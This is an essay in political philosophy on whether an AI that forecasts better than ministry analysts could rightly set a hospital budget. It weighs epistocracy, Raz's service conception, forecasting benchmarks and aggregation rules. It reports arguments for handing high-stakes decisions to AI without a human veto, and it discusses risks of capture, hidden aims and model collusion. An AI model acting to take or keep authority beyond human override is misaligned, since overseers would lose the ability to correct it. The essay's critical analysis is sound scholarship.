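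The exclusion of children from voting is a more ordinary difficulty for Estlund's conjecture that no invidious comparison can be acceptable. Most people accept this exclusion, usually because they think adults are better judges. But adults have biases too. Lippert-Rasmussen suggests they might spend too much on diseases of old age and too little on schools. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund says he is inclined to defend the exclusion, and he admits in a footnote that it raises "an important challenge" to his argument. If a comparison between adults and children can be acceptable, his conjecture is too strong as it stands. A defender of the hospital AI therefore cannot be dismissed just because she says one judge is better than another.

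### Applying the test to the hospital AI

The AI has an advantage over Mill's graduates, because its superiority ranks no citizen above any other. If parliament enacts the AI's budget, a surgeon gets no more votes than a shop assistant, and nobody is told that his neighbour has better judgment. Estlund's conjecture is about comparisons among citizens, so the AI's claim may not be invidious in his sense. The claim might also be mainly factual. Lippert-Rasmussen points out that Estlund's principle, as Estlund states it, covers only comparisons of "normative political wisdom", or wisdom about what ought to be done. It does not rule out saying that one forecaster predicts waiting times better than another.

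But the acceptability requirement applies to every justification of political power, including one that compares a machine with people. It still applies if a parliament defers wholesale to the AI. A supporter might object that the AI has no legal vote and so has only influence, like a majority that happens to agree. But Estlund drew that distinction for voters who each make up their own minds, and this parliament has promised to pass whatever it receives. The supporter's defense of that promise is still that the AI judges better, and this claim must be acceptable to every qualified point of view.

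A midwife at the rural unit could accept that all 80 predictions were correct and still reasonably doubt the AI's values. Suppose it correctly predicts that closing her unit will save stroke patients in the cities and give mothers a longer drive. Closing the unit is right only if saving those patients justifies the longer drives. The AI must weigh one against the other, and the midwife may weigh them differently without being crazy or vicious.

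She may also doubt the people who made the AI. If engineers or officials decided how much a long drive matters, their opinion affects every budget, while hers counts for very little. Anyone who says that the AI weighs things best then implies that these people's judgment is better than hers. This again compares citizens with one another, though the comparison is harder to see than in Mill's list of bankers and foremen. She may also have more ordinary reasons for distrust, for example if the company that built the AI sells equipment to stroke units.

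The demographic objection also has a counterpart for AI. Whatever makes the AI good at predicting may come with something that distorts its recommendations. Perhaps it learned mostly from the records of large city hospitals, because these were the most complete. It could then do well on average but badly on small rural units, and a single score for 100 cases would not show the difference. The ministry could check for this particular problem by scoring the rural cases separately.

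People who suspect AI systems of political bias also have some evidence. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans which way the answers leaned. On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a leftward slant, though Republicans saw a stronger one. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people perceived less slant.

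The study measured how answers looked to readers, so it cannot show that the answers were wrong. An answer can lean left and be correct, and a model that leans left on the death penalty may have no slant on stroke care. But the results still matter to whether everyone could accept the AI's judgment. If many of a conservative's political opponents also see the slant he sees, it is hard to dismiss him as a crank for doubting that an AI adviser is neutral.

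Measuring one bias does not rule out others. Developers can try to correct a slant once they know about it, just as Mill's supporter corrected his sample for race and class. But a model that has learned to sound balanced may still recommend the same budgets as before. Discovering a bias that nobody intended also gives people some reason to suspect others. Lippert-Rasmussen rejects this kind of argument from past mistakes when it applies equally to both sides. Parliament has hidden biases too, so the mere possibility that the AI has unknown biases should not count against it.

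In one respect the AI is easier to check than parliament. The ministry could give it the same closure decision a thousand times, changing only the region or the party that won there, and see whether its advice changed. Nobody can rerun an election this way. If critics from every party could design such tests and publish the results, a person who still distrusted the AI's predictions without any evidence might start to resemble the man who worries about fairies. But the same distrust would be reasonable if the developer allowed no outside testing.

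With enough open testing, every qualified point of view might therefore come to accept that the AI predicts the effects of hospital spending better than the ministry's analysts do. But the resolution depends on the larger claim that the AI knows better than parliament what the country should do with its hospitals, including how much a mother's longer drive matters compared with faster treatment for someone else's stroke. People in the rural district could accept all the AI's predictions and still reasonably reject its judgment about how to weigh the two.

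## Principles that would turn better judgment into authority

The case for the hospital AI still lacks a premise that links better judgment to a duty to obey. "Whoever knows best may rule" would supply one, but it would also entitle Catholics to rule if Catholicism were true. Defenders of epistocracy can offer better principles.

### A right to competent government

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), Brennan argues from the example of three juries that each find a defendant guilty. The first pays no attention during the trial. The second follows some of the evidence but relies on wishful thinking and bizarre conspiracy theories. The third, whose members are Christians, convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. Brennan thinks the defendant has no duty to accept such a verdict, and that a government that knows how the jury decided may not enforce it.

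From this Brennan derives the competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to use force or threats to take people's lives, liberty or property, or to significantly change their prospects, if the body making the decision is incompetent or morally unreasonable, or makes it in an incompetent and morally unreasonable way. Government decisions resemble verdicts because they are often momentous and nobody can opt out of them. Since voters choose who governs, he concludes that people also have a right to a competent electorate.

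The principle concerns how people decide, not whether they are right. Brennan imagines a doctor who asks a witch doctor what to prescribe for bronchitis. The witch doctor throws alphabet soup into burning fat, and the letters happen to spell the name of a drug. Even if it is the right drug, the doctor has wronged the patient by exposing him to a serious risk. A good record doesn't excuse an irrational decision either. If jurors decide many cases carefully and one irrationally, the defendant in that case has no duty to submit to their verdict.

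The principle only disqualifies the incompetent. It doesn't put an expert in charge, and Brennan leaves open whether there should be bosses at all. The AI's supporter therefore needs a further argument. She could argue by elimination that someone must set the hospital budget, that parliament and the ministry are incompetent to do it, and that only the AI is left.

It would be hard to show that parliament is incompetent. The ministry's score of 60 is poor if a coin would have scored 50, but parliament can also hear from doctors, patients and its own researchers. Much depends on whether the AI raises the standard of competence. Brennan proposes an exam for voters and compares it to a driving test, which has a pass mark. If competence works like that, parliament remains competent as long as it decides with reasonable care, however good the AI becomes. A family doctor doesn't become incompetent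 when a better one opens a practice nearby. If "competent" meant "as good as the best judge available", only the best judge could rule, and Brennan would be committed to the authority tenet he wants to avoid.

The AI may still change what reasonable care involves. Brennan defends his principle partly by comparing bad juries to negligent people, and what counts as negligence depends on the tools people have. A surgeon who operates without an X-ray today might be careless, but one who did so in 1850 was not. Once the ministry has a good forecasting system, a parliament that closes a ward without looking at the forecast may be negligent. But this gives members a duty to consult the AI rather than to obey it, because they have taken reasonable care if they read the forecast and have a good reason to vote the other way.

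Brennan also accepts that deferring to someone else can be competent. He describes a voter called Sally who knows nothing about the candidates but knows which one her clever, well-qualified sister prefers. Parliament could defend its resolution in the same way, provided its evidence about the AI is as good as Sally's evidence about her sister. The competence principle would then permit parliament to defer without requiring it to. The mothers could still object if the AI had judged their own unit from bad records, even if it had judged the others well.

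Reiss (2019), in *Expertise, Agreement, and the Nature of Social Scientific Facts*, attacks Brennan's comparison of political judgment to the skill of pilots and surgeons. A pilot and her passengers agree that the plane should arrive safely, and people know a great deal about how to fly planes. Politics usually involves several goals, which are often vague and conflicting, and people know much less about how to achieve them. An economist may understand better than others how free trade would make a country richer and ruin some of its farmers. Reiss denies that she can determine from economics whether the gain justifies the harm, and concludes that there is no such thing as superior political judgment.

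That goes too far, since a jury that convicts a man for his religion plainly judges worse than one that listens to the evidence. Brennan can rely on clear failures like this. Reiss's argument is stronger against anyone who wants to rank competent judges, as the supporter of the AI does.

Reiss also doubts that voters are as bad as Brennan thinks. Brennan reports that during the 2000 presidential election, fewer than half of Americans knew that Al Gore supported abortion rights more strongly than George W. Bush did. Reiss replies that a voter with little time may sensibly go through the few issues that matter to her and decide on the first one where the candidates differ. He cites a study of five presidential elections in which about 75 per cent of voters chose the candidate they would have chosen with full information.

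Brennan accepts Estlund's acceptability requirement, and he agrees that reasonable people would dispute where to draw the line between competent and incompetent voters. He argues only that using his exam to exclude the incompetent is a smaller injustice than letting them rule. A supporter of the AI could make the same argument, but she would have to compare the AI with every realistic alternative, including a parliament that takes better advice.

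### When obeying works better than judging for yourself

Unlike Brennan, the philosopher Joseph Raz offers a principle that could give an expert authority directly. According to his service conception, an authority is justified when obeying it helps people follow the reasons they already have. Its central claim, the normal justification thesis, is that the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second would probably follow the reasons that already apply to him better by accepting the first person's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by acting on his own assessment of those reasons.

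In Viehoff's example from *Authority and Expertise*, someone on your flight has a heart attack. Another passenger is a doctor who cannot do the resuscitation himself but can tell you how. You already have a duty to try to save the sick passenger. On your own you might press on the wrong part of her chest or stop too early. She is more likely to live if you follow the doctor's orders, so you ought to do what he tells you because he tells you to.

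You get this benefit only if you follow the doctor's orders without checking each one against your own ideas about first aid. Checking them would bring back the mistakes and delays he was helping you avoid. Raz therefore thinks an authority's directive replaces your own judgment rather than being one more thing to weigh. He also thinks directives should be based on reasons that apply to the person who receives them, so the doctor has no authority to send you for a coffee.

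The hospital AI might help a minister in the same way. She has strong reasons to keep patients alive and waiting times short, and she may follow those reasons better by enacting the AI's whole budget than by changing whatever looks wrong to her. *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) applies Raz's account to the use of AI in government.

Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz gives the wrong kind of reason for authority. If I would save more money by treating my sister's financial advice as orders, I have a good reason to do so, but she gains no right to command me, and I don't wrong her by ignoring the advice. Similarly, a minister who ignores the AI might be foolish without violating any duty to obey it. A defender of Raz could answer that the duty need not be owed to the expert. If you ignored the doctor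 on the plane, you would wrong the dying passenger, and a minister who carelessly ignored the AI would wrong her patients.

Travis Quigley argues that the service conception doesn't justify setting aside one's own judgment as completely as Raz thinks. People would probably get better results from a habit of obeying that they can break when something looks badly wrong. A minister with this habit would normally pass the AI's budget, but would stop if it proposed closing every maternity unit in the country. If good results are the reason to obey, she seems to have no reason to be more rigid.

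Raz also thinks that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, a condition that Placani criticises in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Rost (2026) applies this condition to a superintelligent ruler in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. The ruler's subjects would not have to understand its reasoning, but they would have to be able to assess its record, and Rost thinks that a very large gap in ability threatens their capacity to do so. The hospital AI is easier to assess, at least on waiting times and deaths, which anyone with the figures can count.

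### Why people may have reason to follow different experts

Viehoff accepts that expertise can justify authority by helping people in roughly the way Raz describes, but he argues that it will hardly ever justify an expert's rule over a whole society. According to what he calls the non-compensation argument, an expert's authority over me is valuable because it compensates for my unreliable judgment, and it can't do that if I am just as unreliable at identifying the expert.

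Suppose a member of parliament judges hospital closures correctly in 60 cases out of 100. Several companies sell AI systems that advise on closures. The good systems are right in 80 cases out of 100 and the bad ones in 40. If she picks a good system half the time, she will still be right in 60 cases out of 100 on average. She gains from obeying an AI only if she can pick a good one more than half the time.

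A political ruler also needs authority over most people in a country, so most of them must have reason to follow the same expert. This can happen where people can recognise good work without being able to do it. Viehoff's example is that he can't make shoes, but he can tell whether they fit. People can judge waiting times in the same way. Political authorities also have to decide how much one thing matters compared with another, and there Viehoff sees no similar test, because people can judge someone's record on moral questions only by comparing it with their own considered views. If a midwife and a stroke patient still disagree about how to weigh long drives against fast treatment after thinking carefully, they are likely to find different advisers reliable.

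People could judge an adviser by how it reaches decisions and ignore the decisions themselves. But Viehoff thinks the qualities everyone can recognise, such as being unbiased and reflective, are too common to single out one ruler. A rarer gift for moral judgment might single someone out, but people would have to use their own moral judgment to recognise it, so they would again disagree about who has it.

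Viehoff notices one way around part of this problem. If I often come to agree with you after I have had time to think, I have reason to trust you when there is no time. Parliament could test the AI this way by comparing its immediate recommendations with the conclusions members reach after a year-long inquiry. The test might persuade each member individually, but members who still disagreed with one another after the inquiry would also disagree about how well the AI had done.

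People could also agree on a ruler without asking who the expert is, as a child obeys a parent because she is the parent. If everyone obeyed whichever AI system carried the health ministry's seal, they would benefit as long as the seal went to the best system. Viehoff expects such arrangements to go wrong in politics, because power and money give people a reason to acquire the mark without the expertise. Citizens who never knew what the seal was supposed to indicate would not notice if it went to a worse system.

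His argument depends on people having different moral outlooks, so it is weaker where they have already settled the aim. In his example, a country's citizens have a democratically imposed duty to limit the spread of disease, and can best fulfil it by obeying the government's chief scientist. The chief scientist may then have authority over them on that subject. If parliament had decided that the hospital budget should save as many lives as possible, the AI might have similar authority over how to do that. But the resolution also lets the AI decide how much saving lives matters compared with everything else hospitals do.

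The supporter probably has a better chance with a different claim, which Viehoff separates from the claim that people must obey experts. An office may have authority for some other reason, for example because a country needs someone to coordinate its hospitals. Everyone then benefits if the more reliable candidate holds the office, even if most people can't tell which candidate that is. So the AI could fill a post without being the source of the post's authority. But Viehoff warns that if officials have authority partly because citizens choose them as equals, as many people think, then abolishing that choice to appoint a better official could weaken the office's authority.

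### Power to whoever gets the best results

The philosophers Richard Arneson and Steven Wall have defended instrumentalism, the view that political power belongs wherever it would produce the most just results over time. On this view, nobody has a claim to rule for his own sake, whether expert or ordinary voter. Brennan cites Arneson in making a similar point about voting. A vote gives each citizen a say over other people's lives as well as her own, and Brennan thinks nobody has a basic right to a say over others.

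An instrumentalist doesn't need every citizen to be able to identify the expert. If the AI's budgets saved 300 more patients a year than parliament's, its opponents would find it hard to explain to those patients why other people's votes mattered more than their survival. But the instrumentalist has to compare whole arrangements, and a score of 80 against 60 is only a small part of that comparison. It also includes how midwives and officials behave under each arrangement and what happens if somebody tampers with the system.

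If an unelected ruler produced more just results, an instrumentalist would have to accept its rule and hold that people's loss of their votes was not in itself unjust. This would be true of a dictator or an occupying army as well as an AI. Instrumentalists can add that such rulers rarely do better for long, because nobody can remove them when they go wrong. That is a good reason to distrust dictators, but it is a prediction about how rulers behave, and enough evidence could show that a particular AI was an exception.

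People who think democracy matters in itself will say that taking away someone's vote is already a wrong. As Rost explains, the philosopher Thomas Christiano bases democratic authority on the demand that institutions treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. *Bearing the Moral Weight* argues on different grounds that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to take responsibility for the decision, even if an AI would be just as accurate.

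An instrumentalist could reply that equal standing is one of the results that matter. Losing the vote would then count as a harm, though a large enough gain could outweigh it. I think this makes instrumentalism more plausible, but it also makes the case for AI rule harder to prove. Besides comparing death rates, supporters of AI rule would have to decide how many lives equal standing is worth, and they couldn't work that out from the AI's predictions.

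She would also have to say who may act on the principle, since nearly everyone who wants power believes they would use it justly. If people need a fair way to decide whose belief to act on, results are not the only thing that matters in choosing a ruler.

### A recent argument for handing decisions to AI

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues, largely on instrumental grounds, that AI systems should make most high-stakes decisions. Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, wrote it as a personal guest post while he was a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. He expects future AI systems to be more virtuous and much more intelligent than people, and to make decisions much faster. He wants them to change their values in response to good moral arguments, because he thinks every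 past society made terrible moral mistakes and ours probably has too.

He doesn't propose to do this with today's systems. People should first have strong evidence that the systems aren't hiding other aims. The systems should also have stable preferences, be good at philosophy, remain willing to revise their values, and have proved themselves on less important decisions, such as running a company.

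Bentham's Bulldog doesn't think humans should keep a veto once AI judges better than they do. He points out that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would not play better if a beginner could veto his moves. This comparison has the weakness Reiss found in Brennan's pilot analogy. Carlsen and the beginner both want to win the game, but Bentham's Bulldog is most eager to overrule people when they want something different from the AI. For example, he expects people would ignore a superintelligent AI that told them to care much more about the suffering of wild animals. Viehoff's argument is strongest here, because people who think the AI is wrong about animals would have little reason to regard it as a better moral judge than they are.

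Bentham's Bulldog answers the objection that this would disenfranchise humans by arguing that voters already hand most decisions to representatives, and that few people object when children can't vote. He finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only for its results. He also suggests that if taking decisions away from humans is wrong, AI systems with better moral judgment would realise this. That may be so, but people have to decide whether to hand over power before the AI can tell them whether doing so is wrong.

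His more unusual reply is that almost all future conscious beings may be digital. If so, and if only humans can vote, keeping humans in charge would disenfranchise far more beings than it protected. This is a serious argument if digital minds can have interests of their own. But it would give them votes for the ordinary democratic reason that the decisions affect them, not because they know better. So it doesn't support giving authority to the hospital AI, because the AI has no stake in whether there is a maternity unit.

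One reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter worried that whoever controls an AI can rewrite its values, so anyone who captured the ruling system would capture every institution at once. The author answered that a system controlled by a company or a state presumably wouldn't be virtuous. The reader replied that its owner could make it virtuous, wait until people had handed over power and then change it. In the essay, Bentham's Bulldog proposes that governments could require the leading models from several companies to agree on a plan, with outside investigators checking for collusion. That would make capture harder, but the checks would have to continue for as long as the systems held power.

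Another reader posted an AI-written critique arguing that we can't verify an AI's superior moral judgment unless we already know the right answers. In a follow-up essay, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog accepts that answers to philosophical questions generally can't be verified, but still thinks it reasonably likely that AI can learn to do philosophy well. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him on Forethought's podcast, doubted that AI systems could evaluate their own philosophy as well as the plan requires. This difficulty doesn't refute the proposal, which depends on strong evidence of good judgment. But the time to hand over power may never come, or people may hand it over on weaker evidence than the essay demands.

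### Would a referendum bind those who voted no?

A doctor may treat a patient because he has agreed to it, but a referendum on rule by AI would not get the same agreement from everyone in the country. Suppose 55 per cent vote to let the AI set the hospital budget, on a turnout of 60 per cent. Only a third of the electorate has then agreed. A midwife who voted no has clearly refused her consent. She hasn't given it by taking part either, because the AI would have ruled her even if she had stayed at home.

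Consent binds only the person who gives it. Viehoff points out that his own consent to parliament's authority would not give parliament general political authority if most other people had not consented and nothing else bound them. Estlund's normative consent would bind the midwife only if it was wrong of her to refuse, and it isn't obvious that refusing would be wrong if the country already has a parliament that can set a decent budget.

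A better argument is that the referendum binds the midwife like any other democratic decision. She had an equal vote and lost. I think this could give her a duty to accept the AI's budgets, at least within the limits that apply to other laws. But the duty would come from the vote and not from the AI's better judgment, so it would be just as strong if the voters had chosen a panel of retired nurses.

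People born after the referendum never had a vote in it. The same is true of any old constitution, and the usual answer is that later generations can change what they inherit. A woman who was a baby at the time of the vote can campaign as an adult to repeal the AI's powers. But if the referendum had made those powers permanent, she would not have the equal say that gave the midwife a reason to accept defeat. Voters can lend their power to an AI, but a belief in equal votes can hardly entitle them to give away everyone else's permanently.

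*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) doubts that people could keep such a loan conditional, because nobody would seem qualified to resist a judgment that everyone regarded as superintelligent, and deference would become blind. This is too pessimistic as a general rule. Patients leave their surgeons without knowing any surgery. Voters could likewise end the AI's rule because the hospitals had got worse, or just because they wanted to decide for themselves again.

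However, the voters need a workable way to take back control. Rost argues that identifiable human institutions must have the authority to override or dissolve such an arrangement, and that using this authority must not require abilities they don't have. Bentham's Bulldog says that an early handoff should ideally be reversible through some legal process like a constitutional convention. In the podcast interview, he and Moorhouse also discussed the opposite possibility, that humans should "tie ourselves to the mast" and give up the power to take back control. No referendum could justify that to people who weren't yet born. To keep the hospital budget decision reversible, the ministry would need both a clause in the statute and enough people who still knew how to write a budget without the AI.

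## How to test whether an AI judges policy better

Most of the principles that might give the hospital AI authority apply only if it judges hospital policy better than the people it would replace. Its supporters' only evidence for this is that it made 80 correct predictions and the ministry made 60. The strength of that evidence depends on what judging a policy involves.

### Predicting, choosing and weighing

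A minister deciding whether to close a maternity unit has to predict what will happen if she does. She also has to choose means to an end, such as the cheapest way to get every woman in labour to a doctor within an hour. And she has to weigh ends against one another, because money spent on shortening one woman's journey could have paid for someone else's stroke treatment.

People can have one of these abilities without the others. Plato's navigator can steer to any port, but studying the stars won't teach him which port the passengers should visit. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* borrows a similar distinction from the political theorist Alfred Moore, who separates "master knowledge" of what is good for the community from the "subordinate" knowledge of specialists. Moore's example is a general, who knows how to fight a war but not whether the country should fight it.

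Predictions are the easiest to score. The ministry writes them down, waits, and counts how many come true. The choice of means is harder to score because nobody sees what the rejected options would have done. Suppose the AI recommends closing the unit, and ambulances then take ten minutes longer. A smaller unit with shared midwives might have avoided the delay, or it might have collapsed within a year.

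One solution is to test the AI in a simulated world, where researchers can go back and try another option. In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) observe that a language model can give economic advice that sounds reasonable but doesn't fit how economies behave. They place a model inside six simulated economies. At each turn, the model receives information about the economy, picks a policy action within fixed limits, and gets a reward that depends on what happens next. A policy may take several quarters to work, so a model that looks only one step ahead will do badly.

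A test like this is only as good as its simulator. It also can't test how well the model weighs competing goals, because whoever designs the reward has already weighed them. The designer of an economic reward, for instance, has to decide how much a rise in unemployment matters compared with a rise in prices.

No later event can settle whether someone weighed ends correctly. The midwife at the rural unit could see all the AI's predictions come true and still dispute its priorities. The ministry could check whether the AI treats similar districts alike, but the AI could weigh ends consistently and still weigh them badly.

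Even a test of predictions involves some weighing of outcomes, because someone has to choose which ones to ask about. The ministry asked about waiting times and emergency admissions, but it could have asked how many women would give birth in a car.

### What 80 correct predictions against 60 can show

The 20-percentage-point difference between the two scores is probably not due to luck. Its standard error measures how much it would typically vary from one set of cases to another. For two independent samples of 100, that is the square root of (0.8 × 0.2)/100 + (0.6 × 0.4)/100, or about 6.3 points, so the difference is just over three standard errors. If the AI and the analysts were equally good, a difference that large would appear in about two tests in a thousand. The true difference could still plausibly be anything from 8 to 32 points.

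This calculation treats every case as a separate piece of evidence. If 40 of the AI's cases came from the same mild winter, one lucky guess about the weather could have decided all 40. But if the cases were separate, the ministry has good evidence that the AI predicts the results of hospital spending better than its analysts do.

It doesn't yet know how hard the questions were. If 75 of the 100 changes made no noticeable difference, someone who answered "no difference" every time would have scored 75 without knowing anything about hospitals. The AI's 80 would then be much less impressive, and the analysts' 60 would be worse than giving that same answer every time.

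The scores also count every mistake equally. The AI's 20 mistakes might include three closures it wrongly expected to be safe, while most of the analysts' 40 mistakes might be about clinics that opened a month late. A patient would then have reason to prefer the analysts.

Because the AI and the analysts answered different questions, nobody can tell whether they make the same mistakes. If they had answered the same 100 questions, and the AI had got 80 right and the analysts 60, the analysts might have been able to correct all 20 of the AI's mistakes or none of them. A ministry should find out how many they can correct before it decides to ignore them.

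A low score on a list of questions also does not prove that someone decides badly. Estlund points out that parents do rather poorly on pollsters' questions about raising healthy and educated children, yet it is hardly absurd to think that they can make good decisions. Similarly, an official who is poor at predicting hospital admissions may know which surgeon will resign if her ward closes.

### Should the best judge decide alone?

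Suppose the AI is right 80 per cent of the time and each of the ministry's officials, working alone, is right 60 per cent of the time. When several officials disagree with the AI, the best decision depends on how many of them there are and whether they make their mistakes independently, so the AI should not necessarily decide every case.

In 1982 the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out how to combine the votes of people with different abilities. Their rule applies to a choice between two options that are equally likely to be right beforehand, when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A voter who is right with probability *p* gets a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the odds that she is right, and the option with more total weight wins. The AI's odds are 4 to 1, which gives it a weight of 1.39, and an official's are 1.5 to 1, which gives her 0.41. If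 three officials all disagree with the AI, their combined weight is 1.22, so the ministry should follow the AI. If four do, their combined weight is 1.62, so the ministry should follow the officials, who will be right in about 56 out of 100 such cases.

But four officials would all oppose the AI in only about one case in 22, and following them in those cases would raise the ministry's accuracy only from 80 to 80.5 per cent. A bigger group would help much more. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of 17 such officials would be right about 80 per cent of the time, as often as the AI. If the AI and the 17 officials all voted using Nitzan and Paroush's weights, they would be right about 86 per cent of the time. So even someone who cares only about correct decisions has a reason not to leave them all to the AI, although it judges better than any single official.

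These results depend on the officials making their mistakes independently, but real officials often read the same briefings. Suppose the ministry's data are misleading in a quarter of cases, and every official gets those cases wrong. Each official is right in 80 per cent of the other cases, and so is still right 60 per cent of the time overall. A majority vote then can't be right more than 75 per cent of the time, however many officials vote. If the bad data don't affect the AI, it will be right about 77 per cent of the time when four officials all oppose it. The weighted vote of the AI and 17 officials will be right only about 74 per cent of the time, so the ministry would do better to follow the AI alone.

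Each official scores 60 in both examples, so the ministry can't tell from individual scores which example it resembles. It has to check whether its officials tend to be wrong about the same cases.

Estlund worries that biased voters can do worse than chance, and he has two other reasons for not basing democracy on Condorcet's theorem. First, the theorem's most striking results concern choices between two options, and political choices usually involve more. Even if voters choose well between closing the unit and keeping it as it is, a third plan may have been better than both. Second, voters must do better than chance by a real margin, and it is hard to say how large a margin we can reasonably assume.

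Estlund's example understates how much the margin matters. He says that 1,000 people who are each right 51 per cent of the time are almost certain to reach the right answer by majority vote. Their majority would actually be right only about 73 per cent of the time, and it would take about 10,000 such people to reach 98 per cent. His case against relying on the theorem is therefore a little stronger than he makes it.

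The political theorist Hélène Landemore is more hopeful about large groups. As *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* explains, she thinks experts can each be better than average and still share blind spots. She therefore favours large assemblies, assuming that more people will bring more ways of thinking. The example of the misleading data supports her point about blind spots, since an official who talks to midwives may add more than another analyst with the same spreadsheet. But a large assembly helps much less if its members all get their information from the same source.

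### How good AI forecasters had become by 2026

AI systems have become much better at predicting events in the news. Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting tournaments, compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots. A score of zero means the two teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the bots did worse. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20.03 over 93 questions. In early 2026 they scored −1.25 over 99 questions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the remaining difference may have been chance. The professionals beat the bots on 64 per cent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals also outscored every individual bot.

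The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. However, the institute had last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

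On 5 September 2026 an AI became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates that it took him less than 150 hours.

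The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and the cup tests forecasts over only four months, while a country lives with a closed maternity unit for much longer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a post in the newsletter Telling the Future, describes such tournament results as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head contests. But the forecaster who wrote it, who works with one of the competing AI companies, thinks AI is now close to human performance, mainly because it can do a week's research in half an hour.

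A minister also needs to know what would happen if she closed the unit and what would happen if she didn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, calls these conditional forecasts. It says that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The people it consulted expected gradual improvement but thought that AI was still worse at conditional forecasts than the top superforecasters.

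Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what effect a policy has. Governments may be more likely to close maternity units in districts that young families are already leaving. An AI could then correctly predict that a district's schools will shrink after its unit closes, even though the schools would have shrunk anyway. Some of the hospital AI's 80 correct predictions might be like this.

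Randomised experiments avoid this problem because chance decides who gets the treatment. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked AI models to predict the results of economic studies from researchers' preregistered plans. Of the 39 papers she began with, 37 used some form of random assignment. She tested each model without internet access and only on papers released after its stated knowledge cutoff.

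The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. If waiting times in a country had a standard deviation of 40 days, that would be an error of about two days in predicting a policy's average effect. Using the average effect from the other papers as the prediction gave a median error of 0.082. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80 per cent of the time, and five of the six models gave ranges that contained it between 75 and 83 per cent of the time.

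This is the best evidence here that AI can predict what policies do. But Vivalt could use only 1,459 of 14,103 possible questions, mostly because she couldn't match the rest to a clear result in the paper. She also chose studies with detailed plans, which she notes may be the easiest to predict. A trial of a new clinic is simpler than a national budget, which changes how doctors, unions and voters behave.

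Her results also show why a government needs more than forecasts to choose a policy. A government that wanted to fund the most promising tenth of these treatments could rank them by their expected effect or by how well they might do if things went well. Switching from one ranking to the other would change the government's attitude to risk but not the forecasts, and it would replace between 21 and 40 per cent of the funded treatments, depending on the model.

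Metaculus compared AI with professional forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute with superforecasters, and Vivalt with statistical rules. None of these tests compared an AI with officials or economists who were deciding what a government should do. The results make it plausible that an AI could beat a ministry's analysts by 80 predictions to 60, but the tests didn't measure whether the AI would choose better policies than a minister who had read its forecasts.

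Some evidence suggests that combining judges helps. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested an AI system on 1,610 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Combining the system's forecasts with the market's gave better results than using the market's alone. Metaculus found that teams of two to ten of the best bots scored around −2 against the professionals, compared with −4.51 for the top bot alone, though the difference could be noise. Much larger teams did clearly worse because they included weaker bots and weighted them equally. Nitzan and Paroush's rule would have given those bots very little weight.

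Asking the same AI several times is not a good substitute for asking different judges. When Vivalt repeated her requests word for word, the new forecasts had an average correlation of 0.97 with the old ones. If an AI has misunderstood something, such as how rural hospitals work, it will probably misunderstand it again.

### When people want to pass the test

A test that works well in research may stop working once it is used to decide who gets power. Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, argues that nobody can reliably identify the people who are competent to vote. He starts from Brennan's account of competence, which requires voters to reason well and to know about current events and social science. An electorate could meet these requirements and still vote for racial segregation, so Kogelmann adds that competent voters must know which policies are morally permissible and be motivated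 to act on that knowledge.

He thinks an exam could test reasoning and factual knowledge, and perhaps moral knowledge too, by asking people to apply ethical theories to particular cases. But it couldn't test motivation, because a selfish person can just write that she cares about justice. The examiners might look for a sign of good motives, such as regular volunteering. But once volunteering earned people a vote, those who wanted power would volunteer too, so it would no longer show much about anyone's motives.

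One vote almost never changes the result of an election. Kogelmann argues that people may still go to this much trouble for one because they vote mainly to express support for their side, much as sports fans spend a lot of money to cheer for a team that would play just as well without them.

Brennan would reply that we don't need to test for motives, because research shows that most people already vote for what they think is good for their country. Kogelmann answers that voting unselfishly is not the same as voting morally. One of the studies Brennan cites found that racial intolerance and political conservatism explained better than self-interest why white Americans opposed busing children to other schools to end segregation.

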